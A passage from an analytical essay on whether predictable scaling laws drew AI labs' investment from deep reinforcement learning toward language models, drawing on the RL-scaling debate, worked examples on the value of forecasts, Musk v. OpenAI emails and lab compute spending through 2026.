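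In *How well does RL scale*, Ord linked RL's poor slope to the small amount of information it provides. A long answer may earn only one mark, right or wrong, while pretraining provides a target for every token. Under the forum version of the essay, a commenter whom Ord calls Jacob replied that a constant disadvantage cannot flatten the slope; the disadvantage would have to grow during training. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same result, its curve would have the same shape but start four orders of magnitude further along the compute axis.

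Ord conceded the point and found a possible cause in DeepSeek's paper on R1. The model's answers grew roughly linearly during training, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If answer length is proportional to the number of training steps, total compute grows as the square of the number of steps, so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, this growth in answer length halves the score's slope against the logarithm of compute.

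Jacob agreed with this calculation and noted that a lab could reduce the problem by controlling the length of answers, though a tighter limit can also lower the performance ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, early progress slowed but the ceiling rose from 0.61 to 0.645. Jacob guessed that matching 100 times more pretraining would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times more RL, which is a hundred to a thousand times less than Ord's estimate. Reasonable estimates can differ this widely when nobody outside the labs has long RL curves to fit.

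Another reader objected that extra inference eventually stops helping, and that RL may raise the level at which it stops. If so, there is no fixed rate for converting RL into inference, because more RL makes some results possible that the old model couldn't reach however long it reasoned. Ord replied that a lab still has to pay for the longer reasoning to get most of the benefit.

Experiments by Cheng and colleagues allow a rough check, using repeated attempts in place of longer reasoning. The researchers let Qwen attempt each problem up to 1,024 times, before and after RL on maths problems, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

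| Attempts per problem | AIME 2024, before RL | AIME 2024, after RL | BoxNet, before RL | BoxNet, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 33% | 4% | 10% |
| 4 | 32% | 54% | 10% | 21% |
| 64 | 66% | 74% | 25% | 34% |
| 1,024 | 90% | 83% | 34% | 51% |

On both tests, the model solved about as many problems in one attempt after RL as in four attempts before it. On BoxNet, the trained model solved as many puzzles in 64 attempts as the original did in 1,024, and with more attempts it solved half as many again. On AIME, the original model solved two more of the 30 problems than the trained model when given 1,024 attempts, but only three of its attempts succeeded on one of those problems and only one on the other. RL therefore seems to have increased the number of problems the model could eventually solve on BoxNet and left it about the same, or slightly lower, on AIME. These were short runs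 on a fairly small model, and repeated attempts are useful to a customer only where something can pick out the right answer. Even so, as the number of attempts grew, the extra inference needed to match the trained model rose from 4 times to at least 16 times on BoxNet, while RL's advantage on AIME disappeared. A single exchange rate of the kind Ord proposes can therefore hold only for a particular test and a particular range of compute.

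## Why a predictable return attracts investment

Even if a lab expected a language model and a game-playing agent to be equally profitable, it had a reason to prefer the one whose result it could forecast. A simple example shows how much a forecast can be worth.

Suppose a training run costs 100 and has an even chance of paying 250 or nothing. It pays 125 on average, so the expected gain is 25, but the lab loses the full 100 half the time.

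Now suppose the lab can first run a pilot that costs 1 and always predicts the outcome correctly. Half the time the pilot predicts failure, and the lab cancels the run and loses only 1. Otherwise it goes ahead and gains 150, less the cost of the pilot. The expected gain is

0.5 × 150 − 1 = 74

This is almost three times as much, although the run itself is no better. Without a pilot, the run would have to pay 348 on success to be worth the same.

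A pilot that is right only 70% of the time still helps. The run is worth 0.7 × 250 − 100 = 75 after a good result and 0.3 × 250 − 100 = −25 after a bad one, so the lab goes ahead only after a good result. The expected gain is then 0.5 × 75 − 1 = 36.5, and the chance of losing the full 100 falls from 50% to 15%. A pilot no better than a coin flip lowers the expected gain to 24, because the lab pays for it and learns nothing. In this example, any pilot that is right 60% of the time or less is a waste of money, because even a bad result would not give the lab a reason to cancel.

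For a language model in 2020, the pilot was a series of small runs with a curve fitted to them. Labs could also run small experiments on game-playing agents, but they had no formula for predicting a large run from them, and a pilot is not worth paying for if labs can't learn anything about the large run from it. Variation between random seeds was probably a smaller problem. If averaging over ten seeds made the pilot fully reliable and raised its cost from 1 to 10, the project would still be worth 65.

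In one respect, the example makes scaling laws look more useful than they are, because its pilot predicts the payoff itself. A scaling law predicts only loss, so the lab still has to guess how much a lower loss will earn.

### Other uses of a forecast

A forecast is useful even after a lab has decided to go ahead, because it could guide how the lab uses its staff as well as its money. In an appendix, Ganguli and colleagues describe how developers use scaling laws to compare ideas on a common scale. If a new technique helps as much as making the model 10% larger, for instance, the lab can choose whichever is cheaper. If techniques that help small models stop helping large ones, developers can spend their time on scaling up instead.

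Developers also use the curves to find faults. If a larger model does no better than a smaller one, Ganguli and colleagues advise looking for bugs, such as rounding errors, bad data or faulty hardware. Hardware faults are common in large training clusters. In *Predictable Scaling and Infrastructure*, slides from an OpenAI talk at a chip industry conference, Cai (2024) puts the average time between failures of a cluster's optical links in minutes. Cai also calls silent data corruption, in which a chip gives wrong results without reporting an error, "disturbingly common". A lab that notices the loss is too high a tenth of the way through a run can save 90% of the run's cost by stopping. In deep RL, by contrast, a flat curve might mean a bug, an unlucky seed or a plateau before the next skill.

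Labs also have to order hardware long before they know how good a model will be. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that building or reserving data centres takes a year or two. In the slides for a talk, Cai gives predictable scaling as the reason to expand training compute rapidly. The talk was partly a sales pitch, since OpenAI wanted the chip industry to build for it.

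Ganguli and colleagues expected predictability to make research spending easier to justify inside large institutions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the case to the public in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, writing that a developer can apparently spend any amount of money and get "continuous and predictable gains".

Forecasts can also discourage investment. Ganguli and colleagues tested whether language models could recommend films by predicting the ratings, from 1 to 5, that people would give them. The typical error fell from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest. Predicting each film's average rating gave an error of 0.98, and the best specialised system reached 0.82. By extending the trend, they estimated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match that system, more than 4,500 times as many as GPT-3. They concluded that such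 a product was unlikely for several years and might not be worth its cost even then. They acknowledged that better algorithms could have changed the answer, but a small experiment had ruled out the most obvious way of building the product.

### A dependable average with surprises

Ganguli and colleagues argue that large language models spread quickly because their loss is predictable and useful abilities keep appearing. Nobody can predict what those abilities will be, which might otherwise put investors off.

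A lower loss tends to improve average performance across many tasks, so a company with many uses for a model doesn't have to know which of them will improve. Suppose it has 1,000 uses, and each has a 30% chance of becoming profitable with the next model. If the uses are independent, the company can expect between about 270 and 330 of them to become profitable, with roughly 95% confidence. A company with only one use, such as one whose agent can only play Dota 2, would be taking a gamble.

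Real uses are not independent, which weakens the argument. If a model still makes up facts too often, that one fault could hold back hundreds of uses at once.

Surprising new abilities add to the appeal of scaling because they attract publicity, customers and recruits. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right and the full 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Unpleasant surprises, such as harmful answers, often come to light only after release, when users bear some of the harm.

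Amodei's account supports the idea that surprises attract investment. In a16z's *Improving AI*, Amodei recalls seeing an early model write simple Python programs that it could not have copied. Nobody had trained it specifically to program, and Python made up perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the text collected from the web. This persuaded Amodei that larger models would become good at reasoning. A forecast of the loss could not have revealed that ability, but it could have made paying for a larger model look less risky.

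### The reasons lab leaders give

Altman came close to stating the third premise in *The Intelligence Age*, where he wrote that deep learning "got predictably better with scale, and we dedicated increasing resources to it". However, deep learning includes deep RL, so this explains why OpenAI scaled up but not why it chose language models.

Sutskever gave Patel a more specific explanation in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that scaling laws and GPT-3 made everyone realise they should scale up, and that pretraining was the recipe they scaled. He called it "low-risk" because companies knew they would get something for their data and compute. By then he was running a rival company built around research, so he had a reason to portray the large labs as followers of an easy recipe.

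According to CEOInterviews' *Jared Kaplan*, Kaplan said in 2023 that the work on scaling laws had helped inspire GPT-3. This is only a summary of what Kaplan said, but it is plausible, since Kaplan, Amodei and several others worked on both the scaling laws paper and the GPT-3 paper. In a 2025 talk quoted in *Lessons from Jared Kaplan*, Kaplan still sounded struck by how "very, very, very precise" the trends had been.

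Predictability may affect how much a lab invests in a project more than whether it does uncertain research at all. *How OpenAI bets, per Reid Hoffman interviews Sam Altman*, a listener's summary of the interview, describes OpenAI as investing in the next big thing when scaling laws give it confidence, and using the rest of its effort to look for new ideas. The wording is the listener's, so it is weak evidence of OpenAI's policy.

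In an interview with Fortune (2025), Brockman said there was "no bend in the scaling laws". But the "fundamental bet" behind OpenAI's spending on data centres was that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can handle complex problems in many fields at a human level, is possible at all, which no scaling law for loss can establish.

Brockman had also expected scale to help before anyone had published a scaling law for language models. In *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, a November 2017 Y Combinator podcast about an RL project, he predicted that hardware would improve faster than people expected and allow much larger models. Years later, in a podcast excerpted in *Two from Greg Brockman*, he recalled that the Dota team doubled its processor cores every week and the agent improved each time. This suggests he did not find RL too unpredictable to fund.

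Amodei disagrees most clearly with a sharp contrast between pretraining and RL. He worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and told Patel in *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* that the same patterns of improvement with scale had appeared in speech recognition, Dota and robotics. He thought robotics, which many people saw as a counterexample, was held back by a shortage of data. In 2020 he wondered whether adding a lot of RL would be more efficient than scaling pretraining further. By 2026, he was calling the supposed difference between RL and pretraining a "red herring", and said Anthropic saw the same kind of scaling in both.

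Amodei had other reasons to favour language. GPT-1 could learn many different tasks with a little extra training, and he described a good language model as "halfway to everywhere". Predicting the next word also gives developers a ready-made training goal, whereas in RL they have to design one, which slows them down. Sutskever made a similar point about data. Developers could use all the data they had in pretraining, but in RL they have to decide which tasks to build. On these accounts, language models attracted investment partly because they were broadly useful and easy to scale.

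Almost all of this testimony comes from after the bet had succeeded, when people may remember a hunch as a calculation. The timing in Amodei's accounts, for example, is unclear. In 2023 Amodei described a view of scaling that had formed between 2014 and 2017, but in 2026 recalled first seeing the scaling in 2019 and giving it even odds. These accounts are consistent if the even odds applied to scaling leading all the way to very powerful AI. Amodei also dates an internal document about scaling to 2017, but remembers that GPT-1 had just come out, which Cai's slides date to June 2018.

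The 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues is closer to the events, though Amodei was one of its three writers. The published scaling laws also probably did not persuade every researcher who could read them. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, Altman recently blamed researchers who were too confident about what scaling could not do.

### A predictable loss and an unpredictable income

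A return can be both predictable and small. Amodei gives a hypothetical example of a company deciding whether to raise its spending on training from $50 billion to $70 billion a year. Progress rises roughly with the logarithm of spending, so the extra $20 billion buys little progress, and the company might do better to spend it on hiring engineers or serving more customers. By Kaplan's 2020 formula, 1.4 times the compute would lower the loss by less than 2%.

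In *Three Observations*, Altman describes a model's intelligence as roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He still expects investment to keep growing exponentially, because he thinks the social and economic value of each further step in intelligence rises faster than exponentially. The case for spending depends on this claim about value, but the essay offers no measurements to support it. In the next table, each run costs ten times as much as the last and makes the model one step more intelligent.

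| Cost of the run | Income if each step earns 10 times as much | Income if each step earns 3 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 50 | 15 |
| 100 | 500 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 135 |

If each step earns only three times as much as the last, the lab loses money from the third run onwards, even if it perfectly forecasts every step in intelligence. The lab may also earn less than the value it creates for society, since competition can pass much of the benefit on to customers.

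OpenAI's experience in 2022 shows that predicting a model's loss is separate from predicting demand for it. The company had predicted GPT-4's loss very accurately, and the model finished training in about August. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT with an older model, GPT-3.5. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman admits he did not expect people to love GPT-3.5. Before the release, OpenAI had been paying about 200 testers to use ChatGPT. Afterward, demand overwhelmed its systems, including the login page.

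The error happened to be in OpenAI's favour, but a lab can also be too optimistic. Amodei trusts the scaling laws but calls forecasting demand a "hellish" problem. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027, and the company could order computing power to match. But if it did, and revenue then came in at $800 billion or the growth arrived a year late, Anthropic would go bankrupt. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*, Amodei therefore wants to buy only as much compute as the company could pay for in a 10th-percentile scenario, one worse than about nine in ten of the outcomes it considers possible.

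### When an uncertain project is worth more

The word "low-risk" can also be misleading, because a lab may value a project either for its certain payoff or because it can find out cheaply whether the payoff will come. The three projects below all cost 100 and pay 125 on average. In the third column, the lab learns the outcome after spending 20 and can stop there.

| Project | Gain without information | Gain if the lab can stop after spending 20 | Gain with a perfect pilot costing 1 |
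|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to pay 125 | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Even chance of 250 | 25 | 65 | 74 |
| One chance in ten of 1,250 | 25 | 97 | 114 |

Early information about how a project will turn out is most valuable for the long shot and has no value for the certain project. An unpredictable project that the lab can stop early is therefore worth more than a safe one with the same average payoff, provided the lab can survive some failures. Even if a lab backed ten such long shots, there would be a 35% chance that all of them would fail.

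Investors do fund long shots in AI. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever* reports that Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion and was valued at $32 billion. Asked how it would make money, Sutskever said that it was focusing on research and that the answer would reveal itself. If investors will fund such a company, unpredictability alone would not have stopped them from funding deep RL.

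Stopping a training run early only helps if the partial results indicate whether more training is worthwhile. OpenAI had no formula for predicting the Dota agent's performance, but the agent's steady progress was a reason to continue. Partial results are much less useful for this decision when an agent learns in sudden steps.

The lab must also be able to avoid the remaining cost, which gets harder as projects grow. It can abandon a small experiment within days, but it has to commit to a data centre a year or two in advance and must still pay for the building even if it can use it for another project. If predictability did attract money, it should therefore have influenced the largest commitments most and the early language models less, since a lab could have dropped those models cheaply if they had performed poorly.

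## What the labs' spending from 2016 to 2026 shows

OpenAI decided in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power, almost three years before its researchers published their scaling laws for language. Its work on the video game Dota 2 did much to persuade it. The best evidence comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. OpenAI (2024) published emails that supported its defence, and GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 court documents, many of them chosen by Musk's side. Neither collection is complete, but most of the emails date from the time of the decisions, so they are better evidence of motive than interviews given after the investment had succeeded.

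The table lists the main commitments and marks which of them a scaling law for language could have influenced. Before 2020 the main published law was Baidu's, from December 2017. It related error to the amount of data, but a lab could not use it to decide how to divide its compute.

| Date | Commitment | Size | Was a language scaling law available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Microsoft offers OpenAI cheap computing | $60 million worth for $10 million | No |
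| August 2017 | OpenAI asks Microsoft to support five-against-five Dota | About $300 million at list prices | No |
| June 2018 to April 2019 | OpenAI Five's main run | 6.7 × 10²² FLOP | Only Baidu's |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 | 1.5 billion parameters | Only Baidu's |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests in OpenAI | $1 billion | Perhaps early results inside OpenAI |
| 2019 | DeepMind trains AlphaStar | 12 agents, each on 32 TPU chips for 44 days | Only Baidu's |
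| 2020 | OpenAI trains GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | Yes |
| 2020 | DeepMind trains Gopher | 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Yes |
| March 2021 | Microsoft invests again | Up to $2 billion | Yes |
| By March 2022 | DeepMind trains Chinchilla | 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Yes, including DeepMind's own |
| January 2023 | Microsoft invests a third time | $10 billion | Yes |
| September 2024 to April 2025 | OpenAI scales up RL from o1 to o3 | More than 10 times the RL compute | For pretraining, but no published law for RL |
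| 2026 | OpenAI's planned compute spending for the year | About $50 billion | Yes, and published curves for RL |

### Paying for Dota

OpenAI began as a small customer for computing. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces Microsoft's offer of computing for $10 million, which Altman sent to Musk in September 2016. According to GeekWire, Amazon had been supplying $50 million worth of computing for the same price.

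Within a year the Dota project needed far more compute. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that each experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, although the agent was still learning a simplified one-on-one game. Adding compute kept improving the results. Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly, and wanted ten times as many GPUs within a month or two. In July he proposed going from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. He wanted hardware spending to grow exponentially after that, and thought OpenAI could build artificial general intelligence with less than $10 billion of hardware.

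Sutskever based his case on history rather than a scaling law. He argued that breakthroughs had tended to come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, so faster hardware would make new ones possible. He expected funding to grow in step with results, and in August it looked as if he was right. OpenAI's agent beat the best human players at one-against-one Dota, and that night Musk wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step, calling the win "the triggering event". Negotiations over a for-profit company followed, so a demonstration of deep RL had opened the way to much larger funding.

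Altman then asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to support the five-against-five version. In an email quoted by PC Gamer, Altman estimated that the project would need about $300 million of computing at list prices and said it would lead to major breakthroughs. Large customers often pay less than list price, but the estimate was more than twice the roughly $135 million in donations that the nonprofit had raised by 2024, according to OpenAI.

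Jason Zander, a Microsoft executive, thought the publicity would help the company's cloud business but called the cost a "non-starter". OpenAI went to Google instead. (Musk's lawyers, in a filing that PC Gamer quotes, state that Nadella did agree to discounted computing for Dota in 2017. They may mean an earlier and smaller request, since Musk thanked Microsoft for its help on the day of the August win.)

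Microsoft's executives discussed OpenAI again in January 2018. Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited and seen no immediate breakthrough. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Eric Horvitz, the chief scientist, had suggested working on AI that extends human abilities instead of AI that beats humans, and sensed little interest. The executives doubted that the work was worth its price to Microsoft, but in the passages GeekWire quotes, none of them objected that RL results were noisy or hard to forecast.

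OpenAI's leaders were confident in RL. That same month Brockman told Musk that OpenAI had a "credible path" in self-play, which Dota and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had validated. He wanted a massive data centre and 900 staff by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017. DeepMind had made a similar bet earlier. Sutskever believed it had rented 5,000 GPUs from another part of Google for AlphaGo, more than eight times the size of OpenAI's whole cluster in July 2017.

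OpenAI's use of compute also reflects Brockman's confidence. Training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 130 billion tokens, about the largest run in Kaplan's scaling experiments, takes 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI Five used more than 50 times as much. That run started half a year after Baidu published evidence that language models improve predictably with data, yet OpenAI still made its largest known run of the period an RL run.

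### From games to language

More than a year before the scaling laws came out, OpenAI was planning to wind down its main RL project. On 17 December 2018 Altman wrote to Musk that after one last Dota tournament "we'll call model-free RL complete". In model-free RL, an agent learns by trial and error, without learning to predict how its surroundings will respond. After the tournament, part of the team would retry the simpler game with a method that makes such predictions. Altman also reported fast progress on language, and hoped for short stories and a good dialogue bot in 2019.

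Altman's email described a project about to finish and gave no hint that its results were too erratic. He did plan to play the unrestricted game, but OpenAI Five could still play only a fraction of the heroes when it beat the champions in April 2019, so OpenAI stopped short of its stated goal. The reason is unclear from his email. It may have been cost, or perhaps the remaining heroes no longer seemed interesting enough.

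OpenAI researchers were working on language while Dota received most of the attention, so the language work was not a sudden change of direction either. Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk's Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026) reports Brockman's May 2026 testimony that Musk had called an early predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its developers that children on the internet could do better. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, so that model presumably existed by then.

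Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion, is the most informative case from this period because the company had earlier refused to pay for Dota. Weeks before the deal, Scott (2019) explained why he had changed his mind in *Thoughts on OpenAI*, an email to Nadella and Bill Gates. He had been "highly dismissive" while the labs competed to produce the most impressive game-playing stunt with RL, but he now called his dismissiveness a mistake because the labs had used the infrastructure from those projects to build language models. He became "very, very worried" when he compared Google's ability to train models with Microsoft's.

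Nadella forwarded the email to Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, to explain why he wanted the investment. In a deposition years later, he said that he and Scott had found OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models more promising than other approaches. Hood expected Microsoft to make money mainly from OpenAI's use of its cloud.

This partly supports the argument, since an investor did turn down a game-playing project and then pay for language models. But the terms had also changed. In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit asking for a discount, whereas in 2019 Microsoft received a stake, exclusive rights to supply computing, and a licence to the technology. In the parts of Scott's email and Nadella's testimony that GeekWire quotes, neither man mentions predictable returns. OpenAI's researchers may have been seeing regular curves by then, but there is no sign that Microsoft relied on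 those curves.

GPT-3 is the first large commitment that the scaling laws can explain. It had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and used almost five times as much compute as OpenAI Five. Its design may be better evidence of the laws' influence than anything its developers said later. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, which fits Kaplan's mistaken advice to favour model size over text. Gopher, which DeepMind finished training by the end of 2020, fits it too. Labs would likely have made this mistake if they were using the formulas to decide how to spend their compute, but they might have approved such large runs without the formulas.

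OpenAI stopped its robotics research in October 2020 and moved the team to other projects, though it confirmed this publicly only in July 2021. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, blamed a shortage of data, and OpenAI said it was making faster progress in RL with human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. The timing also fits a shift of staff towards more predictable work, but the company was still doing RL, increasingly on language models.

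### How labs divided their compute

Estimates for later years cover what labs spent on experiments as well as on released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before listing on the stock market. A final training run is the one that produces a released model, including any RL. The amounts in the last two columns are calculated from their percentages.

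| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Final training runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million (9.6%) | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million (22.6%) | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million (12.3%) | $189 million |

"Everything else" includes small and large experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. Chips often sit idle between experiments, so the final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. The percentages are rough. Excluding one family of MiniMax video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain, lowers that company's figure to about 12%.

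These proportions make it harder to call language model development as a whole low-risk. A scaling law is most useful for forecasting a final run with a settled recipe, and such runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. Much of the rest went to finding the recipe, though some went to the small runs used to make the forecasts. Even so, a lab that wanted only predictable returns would be unlikely to spend nine times as much on other research as on its final runs.

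The share that went to RL is less certain. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-documented case. Its RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues estimate was 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $200,000. A tenfold increase would bring RL to 37.5% of pretraining compute, and a second would bring it to almost four times pretraining compute, making it the lab's largest expense.

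OpenAI took one such step between o1 and o3, and Khatri and colleagues describe a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. But these multiples don't show how much compute either lab started with. When Epoch AI estimated the cost of OpenAI's 2024 models, it assumed that the RL for each reasoning model took between 1% and 30% of the compute used for its base model. This assumed range isn't evidence of how much compute OpenAI actually used for RL.

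It does help set a rough upper limit on the cost. Epoch AI's high estimate for GPT-4o is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 30% of that is 1.5 × 10²⁵. RL uses chips inefficiently because the model spends much of its time generating answers. If the chips ran at a tenth of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour each, the run would cost about $84 million, less than 2% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending for the year. Experiments to develop the method would add to that, perhaps a lot.

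### Rival explanations

Text was plentiful, whereas a game-playing agent needed a simulator and a robot needed experience in the physical world. This difference probably explains the end of OpenAI's robotics team better than predictability does. It explains less well why labs turned to language when they did, because the web already held plenty of text in February 2016, when Sutskever told Musk that researchers were "doing pretty badly with language". Better networks, above all the transformer, let labs make use of that text. The forecasts would also have been much less useful without abundant text, because the usual formulas assume that a lab can keep adding text the model has not been trained on.

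GPT-3's generality is a stronger rival explanation. Customers could ask one model to translate, summarise or write code, and by September 2020 Microsoft had an exclusive licence to it. A licence to OpenAI Five would have had little use. Nadella's testimony supports this explanation for the 2019 investment too, although GPT-2 was far less capable than GPT-3 and he was speaking in hindsight. If generality drove their choice, labs would have preferred language models to game-playing agents even if both had been equally predictable. The record from 2019 fits this explanation at least as well as it fits the one based on forecasts.

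Revenue explains much of the labs' later spending, though not their early choices. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, testified that Altman had told staff in 2022 that they needed to reach $100 million in revenue to secure Microsoft's next investment. Microsoft had asked for evidence of sales, which a forecast of a model's loss could not provide. The companies began negotiating that summer, before ChatGPT was a product. Demand for ChatGPT then far exceeded what anyone had planned for. By early 2023 it had reached its limit of 6 million daily users, and Altman told Nadella that it had turned away 50 million people. Microsoft's $10 billion investment went through that January.

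Competition appears throughout the emails, but it encouraged different kinds of research at different times. In 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs and OpenAI had 600, and Musk repeatedly warned that OpenAI would become irrelevant. OpenAI responded by trying to win at Dota while DeepMind worked on StarCraft. Two years later, Scott's worry about Google led Microsoft towards language models. Rivalry can explain why companies spent so much so quickly, but it can't alone explain why language had become the field in which they wanted to win.

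OpenAI may have come to believe in scale through its game-playing runs. Lopatto and Lawler (2026), reporting from the trial, quote Brockman's testimony that the first Dota agent used 16 processor cores, that the number doubled every week, and that each doubling made the agent twice as good: "There was no limit." His account must be exaggerated, because weekly doubling from 16 cores would reach OpenAI Five's 172,800 in less than 14 weeks, and the project lasted about two years. "Twice as good" also has no obvious meaning for a Dota player. But Sutskever's emails from 2017 confirm that the team believed more compute would keep helping.

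This last explanation poses a particular problem for the argument. Jakub Pachocki, who trained that first Dota agent, later became OpenAI's chief scientist and published its record of pretraining loss. If people like him learned from deep RL to trust large training runs, then RL's apparent success at scale helped lead to GPT-3. They could still have concluded from the scaling laws that language was the better use for such runs.

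### Same information, different choices

After January 2020, any lab could read Kaplan's formulas. If predictable returns were decisive, labs with the same information should have moved in the same direction, and broadly they did. OpenAI and DeepMind both trained huge language models in 2020. Amodei left OpenAI that December, and 14 other researchers eventually joined him at Anthropic. Contrary Research, a site run by an investment firm, quotes him saying that the group shared a belief in scaling and in the need for safety work, because compute alone does not give a model its values.

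That agreement is weak evidence, however, because all three labs could also see how useful GPT-3 was. Large-scale spending had moved to language models, but DeepMind kept working on game-playing agents on a small scale. When its researchers tested scaling laws for RL in 2026, their largest runs each used less than a fifty-thousandth of Gopher's training compute.

The labs disagreed about how much to spend, which makes spending levels a better test. At a conference in December 2025, Amodei warned that some companies were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, and the following February he said that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some rivals. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, interprets the "YOLO-ing" remark as aimed at Altman and argues that Anthropic had underestimated demand. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI may have had slightly more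 compute than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, while Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI. Its estimate for DeepMind alone ranged from the equivalent of about 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic both had years of experience with scaling laws, so better forecasts of loss are unlikely to explain the difference. Income explains more of it. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to the leaked accounts that capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, summarises. For Anthropic, Epoch AI cites a projected loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies costs of about $9.7 billion. OpenAI spent 3.5 times as much in total, but the two companies' spending was much closer relative to revenue:

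| Company | Revenue in 2025 | Costs in 2025 | Costs per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $13.1 billion | $34 billion | $2.60 |
| Anthropic | $4.5 billion | about $9.7 billion | about $2.20 |

The comparison is rough because Anthropic's figures are an optimistic projection and leave out some costs, such as depreciation. Both totals also include the cost of serving customers. But Anthropic's spending later rose quickly with its revenue, which was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock market filing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, or about as much as all its costs in 2025. Its compute spending was growing fourfold each year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. By October it had committed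 to roughly $800 billion of compute, by Mowshowitz's count.

Buying the most compute did not guarantee investors' support either. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from the spring that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares, while Anthropic had shown discipline. Investors had access to the same published scaling laws in both cases, so they seem to have been judging whether each company could earn the money back.

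### Money for RL before the forecasts

OpenAI scaled up RL from o1 to o3, and DeepSeek released R1, before Khatri and colleagues published their scaling curves for RL in 2025. Labs therefore put substantial resources into RL on language models before any public method existed for forecasting the results.

OpenAI may have had a private forecast of RL's returns. Its researchers could have extended the line on the o1 chart of test scores against RL compute. That forecast would have been much cruder than the one for GPT-4's loss, and it would have covered only a few tests. It might still have been enough to justify the next tenfold increase in RL compute, especially when RL was cheap. DeepSeek had little need for a scaling law because it was risking only $200,000.

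OpenAI's move from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is harder to explain by a preference for predictable returns. OpenAI could forecast pretraining loss best, and GPT-4.5 was a very large investment in lowering it. Multiplying Epoch AI's estimates for the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price gives a cost of about $130 million at the low end and $1.2 billion at the high end. OpenAI then used less training compute for GPT-5, according to Epoch AI, and relied more on post-training, the stage that includes RL, where the expected gain was larger but harder to forecast.

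Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could have spent more on GPT-5's post-training, but would have needed more time to learn how and was under strong market pressure. It expected training compute to rise again once OpenAI knew how to scale this stage productively. OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute was still growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. On this account, uncertainty limited how much OpenAI could sensibly spend on one RL run. A preference for predictability may therefore have affected the size of RL investments more than the decision to make them.

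### Missing documents

No public budget shows how OpenAI divided its compute between Dota, robotics and language in the years when its priorities changed. The known training runs only partly fill this gap, because experiments used most of the compute in 2024 and may have done so earlier. Staffing is even harder to track, because Brockman's and Sutskever's emails give totals and hiring plans for the whole company, not for each area.

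It is also unclear when the early scaling results reached the people who made the funding decisions. Kaplan's paper came out six months after Microsoft's first investment, but the experiments must have started earlier. If Altman or Scott saw the curves in the spring of 2019, predictable scaling might partly explain the $1 billion investment. The released emails cannot rule this out, because both sides in the lawsuit chose documents about control and money and had little reason to include loss curves.

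Less is known about DeepMind's choices because the case centred on OpenAI and Microsoft. Outsiders know when AlphaStar, Gopher and Chinchilla came out, but not when DeepMind decided to fund them or which projects lost compute as a result. Much more is now public about Anthropic's finances, but the available totals don't separate pretraining from RL. R&D World reports, for example, that the company spent $9.74 billion on R&D in the first half of 2026.

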